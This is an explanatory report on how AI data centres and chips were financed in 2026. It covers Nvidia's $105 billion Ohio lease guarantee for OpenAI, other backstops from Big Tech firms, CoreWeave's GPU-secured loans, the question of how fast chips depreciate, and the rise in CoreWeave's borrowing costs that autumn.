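The guarantee takes effect in stages as each lease begins, and it declines over 20 years. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia as expecting the first stage in its fiscal 2029, which starts early in 2028, and its exposure to shrink as OpenAI pays rent. If a quarter of the campus opens each year from 2028 to 2031, and Nvidia's exposure on each quarter starts at $26.25 billion and falls evenly over 20 years, the exposure on the first quarter will have dropped by 15% when the last one opens. Total exposure would then peak at about $97 billion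 in 2031, so the full $105 billion would never be at risk at once. The real schedule may be less even, but the exposure will rise and then fall in a similar way.

If OpenAI failed in a credit unwind in 2027, no lease would have begun, so Nvidia would apparently owe little or nothing under its largest guarantee. SB Energy and its lenders would have a half-built campus and no tenant. A failure in 2031 would cost Nvidia far more.

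The potential reward for Nvidia is also large. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress put the company's revenue opportunity at $40 billion per gigawatt for its newest systems. Filling 4.25 GW once would bring in $170 billion, or about $124 billion of gross profit at a 73% margin, the upper end of Nvidia's forecast for next year. OpenAI could then replace the chips several times during a 20-year lease. But as with Nvidia's share purchases, only sales that Nvidia would not have made anyway count as a benefit of the guarantee. OpenAI also has to find the money for the chips, because the guarantee doesn't cover them.

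### The $118 billion ceiling

Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under all its guarantees at 25 October 2026, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio deal accounts for $105 billion of this. The rest must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion, so Nvidia was still adding guarantees after it signed that deal.

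Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, since OpenAI doesn't yet owe any rent on the Ohio buildings.

Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia would also give "selective credit enhancement" to another frontier lab, which she didn't name, for nearly 2 GW of compute. EconoTimes has reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit support for a data centre that the neocloud Nscale plans for Anthropic, which may be the same deal. Nvidia has also signed some data-centre leases itself, for about 15 years each, and is the tenant until it passes them on to other companies, as it expects to do.

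The $118 billion ceiling leaves out much of what Nvidia has promised to neoclouds. Dina (2026), in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, finds $36 billion of "cloud backstops" in Nvidia's filings. At most $13 billion of that could fit under the ceiling alongside Ohio, so Nvidia must count most of it separately.

The best-known backstop is Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave. Under an order that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must until April 2032 buy capacity that CoreWeave hasn't sold to other customers. Nvidia would be paying to rent back chips it had already sold. The agreement lets CoreWeave show lenders that it has a buyer of last resort, but Nvidia's payments would be large only if a lot of capacity went unsold.

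In 2026 Nvidia turned this into a standard product. Kress said that lenders usually want a neocloud to commit its whole data centre to one long-term customer. Under the new structure, Nvidia guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue by promising to pay for part of the capacity, and takes a share of any revenue above that minimum. For example, if the guaranteed minimum is $600 million a year and customers pay $900 million, Nvidia pays nothing and collects a share of the extra $300 million. If customers pay $450 million, Nvidia owes $150 million.

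Outside lenders decide on each project and put up the money, which is consistent with Kress's statement that "we're not making loans." But the minimum is meant to persuade them to lend, and Nvidia bears the first part of the loss if demand is weak. Unlike an ordinary guarantor, Nvidia also gets a share of the gains.

Investors would normally look for the exact terms in Nvidia's quarterly report, but the latest one, filed on 26 August, covers the period to 26 July. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for the next one after finding "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company blamed senior managers for failing to report relationships and to set the right tone. Nvidia planned to file within a five-day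 extension. The $118 billion therefore comes from the shorter commentary that accompanied its November results.

That explanation gives no reason to think the guarantee figures are wrong, but they depend on management's estimates more than sales figures do, and the weaknesses concern management. The US securities regulator is also reportedly examining Nvidia's accounting, though the scope is unclear.

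### Google and Meta

Google has a similar reason to support Anthropic's landlords, since it owns part of Anthropic and Anthropic uses Google's chips. In December 2025, the Bitcoin miner Hut 8 agreed to lease 245 megawatts of data center capacity in Louisiana for 15 years to the neocloud Fluidstack, which would run the site for Anthropic. The rent totals about $7 billion, which Google promised to cover if Fluidstack didn't pay. Google is thus exposed to Fluidstack as well as to Anthropic, since Fluidstack could fail through bad management even if Anthropic's business was thriving.

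Google's parent, Alphabet, had $43.8 billion of credit backstops for data-centre vehicles in mid-2026, by Cape Fear's count. The total covers all the vehicles Alphabet supports, whoever uses the buildings. Before Nvidia signed the Ohio deal, it guaranteed far less than Alphabet.

Meta has backed its four-year leases on the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana with a residual value guarantee of up to $28 billion, slightly more than the project borrowed. Meta considers a payment unlikely, so it has recorded no liability.

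Meta could end up paying both rent and the guarantee, though the two are sometimes described as alternatives because Meta either stays and pays rent or leaves and pays for the lost value. If Meta leaves after four years, when the guaranteed value is $25 billion and the best offer for the site is $15 billion, it owes $10 billion on top of four years of rent. Cape Fear points out that Meta's own figure for its maximum exposure adds the two together.

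Meta owes both the rent and the guarantee, so the guarantee protects the lender if Meta decides it no longer needs the site, but not if Meta cannot pay. The Ohio deal is safer in this respect because OpenAI owes the rent and Nvidia backs it. How much safer depends on whether the two companies would get into financial trouble at the same time.

### What makes up the Fed's $3 trillion

The Federal Reserve's figure of more than $3 trillion for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle includes much more than promises like these. Lichtenberg reported that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

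The Fed published only totals. Cape Fear rebuilt them from the seven companies' own filings, using the accounts closest to 30 June 2026, and arrived at $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases yet to start | $1.14tn | 36% | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93tn | 61% | Alphabet, $707bn |
| Guarantees for other companies | $0.115tn | 4% | Alphabet, $51bn |

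Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee in August, so it is missing from the table. Adding it nearly doubles the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the new total. Cape Fear's classification of Alphabet's $43.8 billion of credit backstops as guarantees is a judgment call, and without them the original 4% share falls to about 2.3%.

The rebuilt total is close to the Fed's, but the parts don't match exactly. Cape Fear found more in leases than the Fed's chart appears to show, and about $25 billion less in contracts and guarantees. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the Fed hasn't explained everything it counted.

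Most of the $3 trillion is therefore money that seven large companies expect to pay for things they have ordered. Some of it has little to do with AI, because Alphabet's $707 billion includes content contracts as well as energy and supplies. The same chip can also be counted twice, if a cloud company has ordered it from Broadcom and Broadcom has ordered the parts from its own suppliers. A company that pays rent gets the use of a building, whereas a guarantor that pays for a failed tenant may get very little.

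The Fed warned that the figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. A company that will pay $1 billion of rent every year for 20 years has a nominal commitment of $20 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it would need only about $11.5 billion today to cover those payments. A $20 billion bond appears in the accounts at roughly $20 billion from the day the company sells it. Adding the $3 trillion to the seven companies' debt, which the Fed expects to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, would therefore overstate what they owe.

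These figures are also maximums. The rebuilt total counts Meta's $28 billion guarantee in full, although Meta considers a payment improbable. The total measures how much of other parties' losses could fall on the guarantors, which is what the Fed wanted to know, but not how likely they are to have to pay. It excludes commitments made by companies such as SB Energy and OpenAI.

However, the 4% understates how much weaker companies depend on the seven. A developer with a signed Microsoft lease can borrow against it, much as SB Energy can borrow against Nvidia's guarantee. Leases yet to start are ten times larger than guarantees. They let a weak company borrow on a strong one's credit just as effectively, though with a lease the strong company intends to use the building.

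### When the guarantor is in trouble too

A guarantee is worth most if the guarantor is healthy when the customer fails. Home insurance works partly because a fire in one house doesn't bankrupt the insurer. A guarantee carries what bankers call wrong-way risk when the conditions that trigger it also weaken the guarantor.

Suppose a chipmaker has guaranteed $100 billion for one customer. In a given year there is a 10% chance that the customer fails and a 10% chance that chip sales slump. If the customer fails in a normal market, the chipmaker soon finds a new tenant and loses only $20 billion. In a slump it struggles to find one and loses $70 billion.

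The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the average loss after a failure. It depends heavily on whether the two events tend to come together:

| | Independent | Often together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in a slump | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Chance of failure in a normal market | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Overall chance of failure | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average loss after a failure | $25bn | $47.5bn | $70bn |
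| Expected loss | $2.5bn | $4.75bn | $7bn |
| Chance of a failure and a slump in the same year | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

The expected loss nearly triples across the columns, even though the customer is equally likely to fail in each. The last row is worse still for the chipmaker. If a slump also costs it $60 billion of profit, its chance of losing $130 billion in a single year rises from 1% if the events are independent to 10% if they always coincide.

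Nvidia is probably closer to the middle column than to the first. OpenAI could fail for its own reasons, perhaps because customers preferred Anthropic, and Anthropic might then want the Ohio site. But if OpenAI failed because people were paying less for AI in general, other labs would cut their orders too. Any new tenant would also generally have to use Nvidia's chips, which rules out some candidates.

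Kress argued in August that "our risk is limited" because Nvidia's systems can be moved to other customers. This is reasonable while chips are scarce, and she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. But the Ohio leases begin after that, so the scarcity she forecast would protect Nvidia mainly before its largest guarantee takes effect. The buildings may hold their value better than the chips, since good sites with enough electricity are hard to find.

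She also said that the labs Nvidia expected to support with its balance sheet would contribute roughly a quarter of its business next year. On Nvidia's latest growth forecast, that would be about $185 billion of sales and more than $130 billion of gross profit. If those labs stopped buying and nobody replaced them, Nvidia would lose more gross profit in one year than the cap on its Ohio guarantee.

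Nvidia's finances look strong enough for either problem alone. The balance sheet that Nvidia (2026) filed in August shows $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities, against $33.4 billion of debt. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in six months, and at that pace it would need less than nine months to cover $105 billion. But much of that cash comes from selling chips for AI, so the calculation is least reliable when Nvidia would have to pay.

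### Second thoughts at Nvidia

In spring 2026, well before the public had doubts about the guarantees, Kress reportedly questioned how Nvidia valued them and how it chose the borrowers it supported (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult*). Her public defence of the deals in August is somewhat at odds with those doubts, although by then Nvidia had cut back the Ohio guarantee, partly because of her scepticism.

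The chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also having second thoughts by August, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Dina summarises. Huang told the finance team that large cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more components on order than it needed. He asked staff to find a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worthwhile, and by the end of the month Nvidia had paused some deals. The excess components fit poorly with Nvidia telling investors that same month that it was short of supply. In October Huang told the heads of neoclouds to get their own customers to pay upfront.

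Nvidia has taken on some of the risk that demand for AI compute will fall. Under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, disclosed in September 2025, it must buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, through April 2032. It has also guaranteed a partner's data-centre lease, and would have to pay if the partner defaulted. In a credit unwind, Nvidia could face these payments just as its own chip sales were falling.

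Kress held the job for 11 days. Huang, who had agreed to the Ohio guarantee, returned on 23 November and is again in charge of deciding on new ones. He had started the pullback himself, so Nvidia is unlikely to be as generous as it was in July, and Kress remains finance chief. Startups and neoclouds that had counted on Nvidia's support were already expecting less of it. Those without a guarantor have to offer lenders other collateral, which for most of them means their chips.

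## Loans secured on GPUs

In early 2023, executives at the investment firm Blackstone debated whether to give billions of dollars to CoreWeave, then a little-known company, according to Campbell's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. The main collateral CoreWeave could offer was Nvidia chips and its contracts with the customers who would rent them. By 30 September 2026, it owed $17.6 billion on seven loans secured this way, according to the balances listed in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026).

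Loans secured on GPUs are delayed draw term loans. The lenders commit to a maximum sum at the start, and the borrower draws it in steps as chips arrive, much as a bank releases a construction loan while a house is being built.

### How the loan works

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a $3.1 billion loan, signed in May, sets out most of the process, with the customers' names blacked out.

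CoreWeave first signs contracts with customers, two in this case. It creates a special-purpose vehicle, transfers the contracts to it and sells it the chips. The vehicle is the borrower and has no other business, so CoreWeave's other creditors have no direct claim on the chips.

The vehicle can draw money only for chips that it owns and that have reached the data centre or somewhere close by. The halls that will house them must already have electricity, with enough power contracted for the full term of the customer's agreement. These conditions keep lenders from financing chips that sit in boxes waiting for a grid connection.

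The advance rate is 71.42%, so lenders provide about $71 million of every $100 million in equipment costs and CoreWeave has to provide the other $29 million. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase in January 2026 would cover CoreWeave's contribution to about $7 billion of equipment at this rate, or $20 billion at a 90% advance rate.

Once the chips are running, the customers' payments go into an account pledged to the lenders. The vehicle must use the money in this order:

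1. Running costs, such as rent, electricity and insurance
2. Fees for the banks that administer the loan
3. Interest
4. Scheduled repayments of the loan
5. A reserve equal to the next three months' interest and one month's repayment
6. Management fees to CoreWeave and other expenses
7. Anything left over, which can go to CoreWeave if the loan is in good order

The vehicle pays running costs before it pays lenders because chips earn nothing without electricity. If either party to a customer contract breaches it badly enough for the other to end it, a "cash trap" takes effect between steps 5 and 6, and the vehicle must hold the remaining money instead of passing it to CoreWeave.

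The vehicle repays the loan monthly, at percentages fixed when the parties signed. Interest is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. If the vehicle misses a payment, CoreWeave has 30 days to cover it with new equity. After an initial period, CoreWeave can do this in no more than three months out of any four.

If the vehicle defaults, the lenders can demand the whole loan at once and take the collateral, which includes the chips, bank accounts, customer contracts, data-centre leases and shares in the vehicle. By taking the shares, they could keep the data centre running under a new owner, which would usually be worth more than selling the used servers. CoreWeave also guarantees this loan, so the lenders could pursue the company for any shortfall.

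The agreement is particularly strict about customers. For most of the project's other contracts, CoreWeave gets 90 days to arrange a replacement before losing one counts as a default. It gets no such period if the customer contracts are cancelled in full. By contrast, the agreement's formula for depreciating the chips spreads their cost evenly over six years, regardless of their resale value.

### The customer's name sets the price

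CoreWeave's first two loans were $2.3 billion in August 2023 and $7.5 billion in May 2024, according to its lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (2024). Under the 2024 loan, the lenders would finance 90% of the equipment for customers with investment-grade ratings but only 60% for weaker ones, at 13 percentage points above SOFR.

In July 2025, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan for chips to serve OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). Another of its loans advances 90% on one class of contract and 75% on another, and these contracts are reportedly with Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave still owed $3 billion on that loan in mid-2026.

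CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 was the first loan secured on GPUs to get an investment-grade rating. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) reports that Moody's rated it A3, three notches above the lowest investment-grade rating. CoreWeave itself is rated high yield and doesn't guarantee the loan. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) puts the Meta contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more, which is at least 2.2 times the full loan, though running costs have to come out of that. If the loan covered 90% of the equipment's cost, the equipment would have cost about $9.4 billion, or only 1.1 times the loan.

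The terms of four loans show how much the customer matters:

| Loan | Customers | Maximum advance rate | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier part of the $7.5bn loan, May 2024 | Below investment grade | 60% | 13.00 points |
| $8.5bn, March 2026 | Meta | 90% | 2.25 points |
| $3.1bn, May 2026 | Two, unnamed | 71% | 4.50 points |
| $4.35bn, December 2026 | Meta | More than 90% (planned) | 3.00 points |

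The lenders rely mainly on the customer to pay, with the chips as a fallback. In May 2026 they charged twice the margin of the March loan, and the May loan was rated below investment grade (Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, according to CoreWeave). Yet the May collateral could lose 29% of its value before it was worth less than the loan, compared with 10% in March. If the chips were the main security, the May loan should have had the lower margin.

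The December loan also funded CoreWeave's service to Meta. Investors offered more than $10 billion for it, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), although EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts the figure at more than $8 billion. Either figure is about twice what CoreWeave sought. But the loan's margin was three-quarters of a percentage point higher than in March, and CoreWeave sold the loan at 98.75 cents on the dollar, which raised its borrowing cost slightly further.

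Before the sale, CoreWeave expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this with 5.85% on Meta's own five-year notes and nearly 18% on some of CoreWeave's unsecured notes. Lenders in late 2026 were therefore still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips, as long as Meta was paying for them.

### How a customer can delay or leave

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed under take-or-pay contracts. But customers have to pay only for capacity that CoreWeave makes available, and Cape Fear Advisors found in the filed agreements that customers have several ways out of their commitments.

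If an event outside CoreWeave's control delays delivery for 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the order and recover any unused prepaid fees. Meta has a similar right to a refund, but the public copy of its contract omits the length of the delay required. CoreWeave may already have spent the money on construction. Prepayments also reduce the income left to repay the loan later, so an amendment to one of the loan agreements (filed by CoreWeave and reproduced by Boardroom Alpha) subtracts them from projected contract income.

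If CoreWeave fails to provide the promised service, the customer may be able to terminate the contract. On the four newest loans that Cape Fear Advisors examined, a breach serious enough to allow termination triggers the cash trap even before the customer decides whether to leave. CoreWeave would then stop receiving the project's surplus cash just as it needed money to fix the problem.

A customer might stay but renegotiate its contract to pay less. Two of the older loans require projected contract income to be at least 1.4 times the remaining debt payments. If a customer has $700 million left to pay on its contract, the remaining debt payments can be up to $500 million. If the customer negotiates that down to $560 million, the limit falls to $400 million and CoreWeave has to repay some of the loan early. On one of these loans, the lenders must also agree before a changed contract can reduce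 repayments below the original schedule. Otherwise, CoreWeave has to cover the difference from other funds.

Most of the loans were backed by customer contracts that lasted at least as long as the debt. In August 2026, however, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that average about three, with customers including AI, technology and financial companies, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Repayment in roughly the final two years therefore depends on customers renewing or new ones replacing them. Kirkland & Ellis present this structure as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for GPUs, though the lenders also limited their advance rate to 70%.

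CoreWeave charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. Three years at the higher rate would bring in at least $120 million per megawatt, about as much as five years at the lower rate. If the August contracts earn close to the higher rate, the lenders could get much of their money back before the chips have to be rented to new customers.

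CoreWeave had not disclosed a cash trap, refund or termination on any of these loans by late November 2026. But in the third quarter it moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue because the contracts "became cancellable". The commitments were therefore weaker, though the customers had not necessarily cancelled anything.

### A $1 billion example

Suppose a vehicle buys $1 billion of chips using an $850 million loan and $150 million from its parent company. It repays the loan at 9% interest in five equal yearly payments of about $219 million. After running costs, it has $280 million a year left from its only customer's payments, or 1.28 times the yearly loan payment.

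The customer leaves after two years. By then the vehicle has paid the lenders $437 million, but nearly a third of that was interest, so it still owes about $553 million. Whether the chips are worth that much depends on how quickly they lose value:

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips, losing 20% a year | Chips, losing 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $708m | $800m | $650m |
| 2 | $553m | $640m | $423m |
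| 3 | $384m | $512m | $275m |
| 4 | $200m | $410m | $179m |
| 5 | $0 | $328m | $116m |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, the lenders could sell them for $640 million at the end of year two and get all their money back. At 35% a year, they would get about $423 million and be $130 million short, before the costs of the sale. They would break even at a loss of about 26% a year. At 35%, the chips are worth less than the outstanding loan at the end of every year until the vehicle has paid it off.

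The lenders might prefer to find a new customer. If the chips now bring in only $100 million a year after running costs, that covers 46% of the annual payment, and the parent must cover the remaining $119 million each year or let the vehicle default.

The cash left after running costs can fall by nearly two-thirds even if rents fall by much less, because running costs stay much the same. Say the original customer paid $400 million a year and running costs were $120 million, leaving $280 million. A new customer paying $220 million, or 45% less, would leave only $100 million. A drop in rent of just over 15% would leave less than the $219 million the lenders are due.

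Low rents would also reduce what the lenders could sell the chips for. A buyer who wants a 9% return and expects $100 million a year in rent for four more years would pay about $324 million. Buyers would pay the $640 million valuation only if they expected about twice that rent. So lenders cannot rely on resale to protect them from a collapse in rents.

A loan like CoreWeave's from August could run into the same problem without anyone breaking a contract. If the customer in the example had signed for three years and left when the contract ended, the vehicle would still owe $384 million.

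### How long AI chips stay useful

A company that buys $1 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years reports a cost of about $167 million a year. If it expects to use them for three years, it reports about $333 million a year. It spends the same cash either way, but assuming the longer life makes its reported profits much higher in the early years.

The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were assuming overly long lives for their computing equipment to inflate their profits. At the start of that year, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half years. CoreWeave assumes six years.

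The case for a short life is mostly economic, since chips can keep working for years after they stop being worth running. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a Microsoft paper by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), notes that competition and frequent new generations of GPUs keep lowering the price of AI output at any given level of capability. To keep earning the same return, owners have to cut their costs just as quickly, but much of the cost is what they already paid for the hardware, which they can't reduce.

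Better software could help or hurt the owners of old GPUs. St. Amant and colleagues grouped requests of similar length on separate sets of machines and needed about half as many GPUs to serve the same traffic. This makes every chip more productive, including old ones, and might help owners find work that suits older hardware, but it also means fewer chips are needed for a given number of users. Owners of old chips benefit only if people respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it.

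The best evidence that GPUs have a long useful life is that customers still want old ones. Nvidia's H100 came out in September 2022, and companies now use it to run and adapt models and to train small and medium-sized ones. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that when one contract for H100s ended, the company quickly re-leased the chips at about 95% of the original price. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and this was one batch in a tight market.

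Resale prices would be a more direct test for a lender, but used AI servers have no large public market. Rents give a rough idea of their value. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in use 80% of the time would earn about $19,000 a year before electricity, space and staff. Kahn's estimate of what CoreWeave had spent on GPUs by 2025 works out to about $30,000 per GPU. A four-year-old chip that still earns that much is worth something, but the calculation is of little use for estimating the price if lenders had to sell 50,000 of them in a month.

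### Rents rose in autumn 2026

H100 rents had fallen a long way from their 2023 peak before they turned upward. On 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The article attributes the rise to a shortage of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which led companies to rent H100s instead.

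Newer chips cost even more, at $4.56 an hour for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200. The B200 cost about twice as much as the H100, so it was the cheaper choice for any job it finished more than twice as fast, if a customer could get one.

Rental prices for some GPU models were still rising in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November and the more advanced B300 at $10.85. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. The B200 figure is 41% above Ornn's from September, but the two may not measure the same thing.

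That matters because the measures can disagree widely. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Compared with September's $3.28, rents appear to have fallen sharply by the first measure and risen by the second. Ornn's own price also moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. Such swings would worry a lender whose loan depends on rents staying within 15% of today's.

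Rents appear to have risen between August and late November, especially for newer chips. Burry's critics can fairly say that the H100 has held up better than a three-year life would suggest. But if a shortage of newer chips caused the rise, it reflects supply in 2026 more than how long a GPU lasts. If that shortage is now easing, as early December reports of unsold servers suggest, older chips would probably lose customers first.

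Chip loans also carry wrong-way risk. A neocloud is most likely to default when GPU rental prices have fallen, and its lenders would then be competing with other lenders to sell or rent out the same kind of chips.

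## How much debt the neoclouds carry

Loans secured on GPUs made up less than 40% of the $46.9 billion that CoreWeave owed on 30 September 2026. The parent company owes most of the rest, and no particular customer's payments are set aside to cover it. Investors turned against this kind of debt in autumn 2026.

### Measuring a debt load

Leverage is how much a company owes relative to what it owns or earns. One common measure divides debt minus cash by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). This makes a neocloud's debt look more manageable, because EBITDA doesn't subtract the falling value of its chips.

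Interest cover is operating profit divided by the interest bill. A company with a cover of 3 could lose two-thirds of its operating profit and still pay its interest. If cover is below 1, the company isn't earning enough to meet both its interest and the depreciation on its equipment.

A maturity wall is a large amount of debt that comes due at about the same time. Companies often repay old debt by borrowing again, so a wall is most dangerous when lenders have cut back on lending.

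Suppose a company owns data centres worth $10 billion and owes $7 billion, including $2 billion due next month. If nobody will lend it the $2 billion, it is illiquid and defaults, even though it owns more than it owes. If its data centres fall in value to $6 billion, it is insolvent, even if no debt is due for three years. A patient lender could rescue the illiquid company and be repaid in full, but somebody has to take a loss on the insolvent one. Illiquidity can also cause insolvency if the company has to sell its data centres quickly and cheaply.

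### What CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier (Global Data Center Hub, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, 2026). Its adjusted operating income of $379 million covered 45% of its $846 million interest bill. Its operating income under standard accounting rules was $207 million, which covered only 24%. Overall, the company lost $709 million (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026).

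CoreWeave could still pay its interest, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. Its operations generated $1.98 billion in cash after interest. Custom
prepayments added $2.13 billion to that figure, while an increase in unpaid customer bills reduced it by $1.74 billion. Without these two effects, it would have been about $1.6 billion.

Growth is much more expensive. CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion on equipment during the quarter, $7.5 billion more than its operations brought in. The gap had widened every quarter and totalled $17.9 billion over nine months. Borrowing filled most of it, as the balances compiled by Cape Fear Advisors show:

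| Debt at 30 September 2026 | Amount | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Loans secured on GPUs | $17.6bn | The customers of each project |
| Vendor financing | $6.9bn | The parent company |
| Bank credit line | $1.2bn | The parent company |
| Everything else, mostly unsecured and convertible notes | $21.1bn | The parent company |

The vendor financing grew by $2.7 billion in three months, so suppliers were extending CoreWeave more credit shortly before bond investors lost confidence.

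CoreWeave must repay almost $11 billion in 2027, up from $6.2 billion as of the end of June. If operations kept bringing in $1.6 billion a quarter, CoreWeave would have $6.4 billion for the repayments and would need to refinance about $4.6 billion, even if it bought no new chips. The gap could be smaller because profits are growing, or larger because interest is growing too.

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the 2027 repayments, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, fall outside the loans secured on GPUs. The parent company has to repay or refinance this part itself. CoreWeave's debt costs 7.9% a year on average, so refinancing this part at 16%, roughly what the parent's bonds yielded in November, would add about $380 million to $550 million a year in interest.

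CoreWeave also faces a second, later round of large repayments. *中金：AI“次贷”的金融裂缝* (2026), from the Chinese investment bank CICC, estimates that about $15 billion of CoreWeave's debt comes due in 2031 and 2032.

### How the parent could fail first

Each special-purpose vehicle pays its own lenders before it passes any money to CoreWeave. CoreWeave uses what it receives to pay bondholders, suppliers and staff, and to cover its share of new equipment. It can therefore run out of money while every vehicle is still paying its lenders.

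A hypothetical parent company has two vehicles. Each has $300 million a year left after running costs and pays its lenders $220 million, so together they leave the parent $160 million. The parent pays $100 million a year in interest on $1 billion of its own bonds, which leaves it $60 million. If nobody will buy new bonds when the old ones mature, the parent defaults, while the vehicles' lenders still get $440 million a year.

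CoreWeave's parent company guarantees most of its financing vehicles' loans, and lenders can pursue it for $41.6 billion, or 89% of all the debt. A vehicle that loses its customer could therefore put the parent in financial trouble. The vehicles also depend on CoreWeave to run their machines, so a bankrupt parent might fail to provide the service their customers are paying for, though lenders would have good reason to make sure its staff were still paid.

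### The stress of autumn 2026

CoreWeave borrowed easily without collateral in the first half of the year. In its second-quarter results, it reported raising more than $10 billion from unsecured bonds and convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. The bonds it sold in June yielded 9.675%.

CoreWeave bonds yielded about 15% by the week ending 16 October, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a new buyer pays less for the same interest and repayment. Reuters called the prices distressed and the week one of the clearest market tests of private credit's role in AI, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

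The cost of insuring the bonds also jumped. Investors insure them through credit default swaps, priced in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the insured sum per year. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that the price peaked above 1,140 basis points that week. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost more than $1.14 million a year. In September the price had been about 800 basis points. An analyst at S&P Global considers 1,000 a general sign of distress.

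CICC converted a price of 1,100 basis points into a probability of default. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the yearly default rate implied by the price is

λ = 0.11 / (1 − 0.40) = 18.3%

and the chance of a default within five years is 1 − e^(−5λ), or about 60%. This isn't a forecast. Sellers of insurance charge more than the losses they expect, so the true probability is probably lower. The result also depends on the assumed recovery. If bondholders would recover only 20%, the same price implies a probability of about 50%.

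The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again on 22 October as a Korean neocloud's shares did badly in their market debut (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). By 6 November the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bond had passed 16% (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). The bond pays 9.625% interest a year, so that yield implies a price of roughly 77 cents on the dollar. Insuring the debt of the strongest AI companies was also becoming more expensive, though from a low level. Insuring CoreWeave's debt still cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's.

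On 10 November CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that the company would not borrow in the unsecured debt market "at current yields". Its finance chief said this applied through 2027. CoreWeave also raised its revenue forecast, but one analyst still called the company "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*.

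### What CoreWeave could still raise

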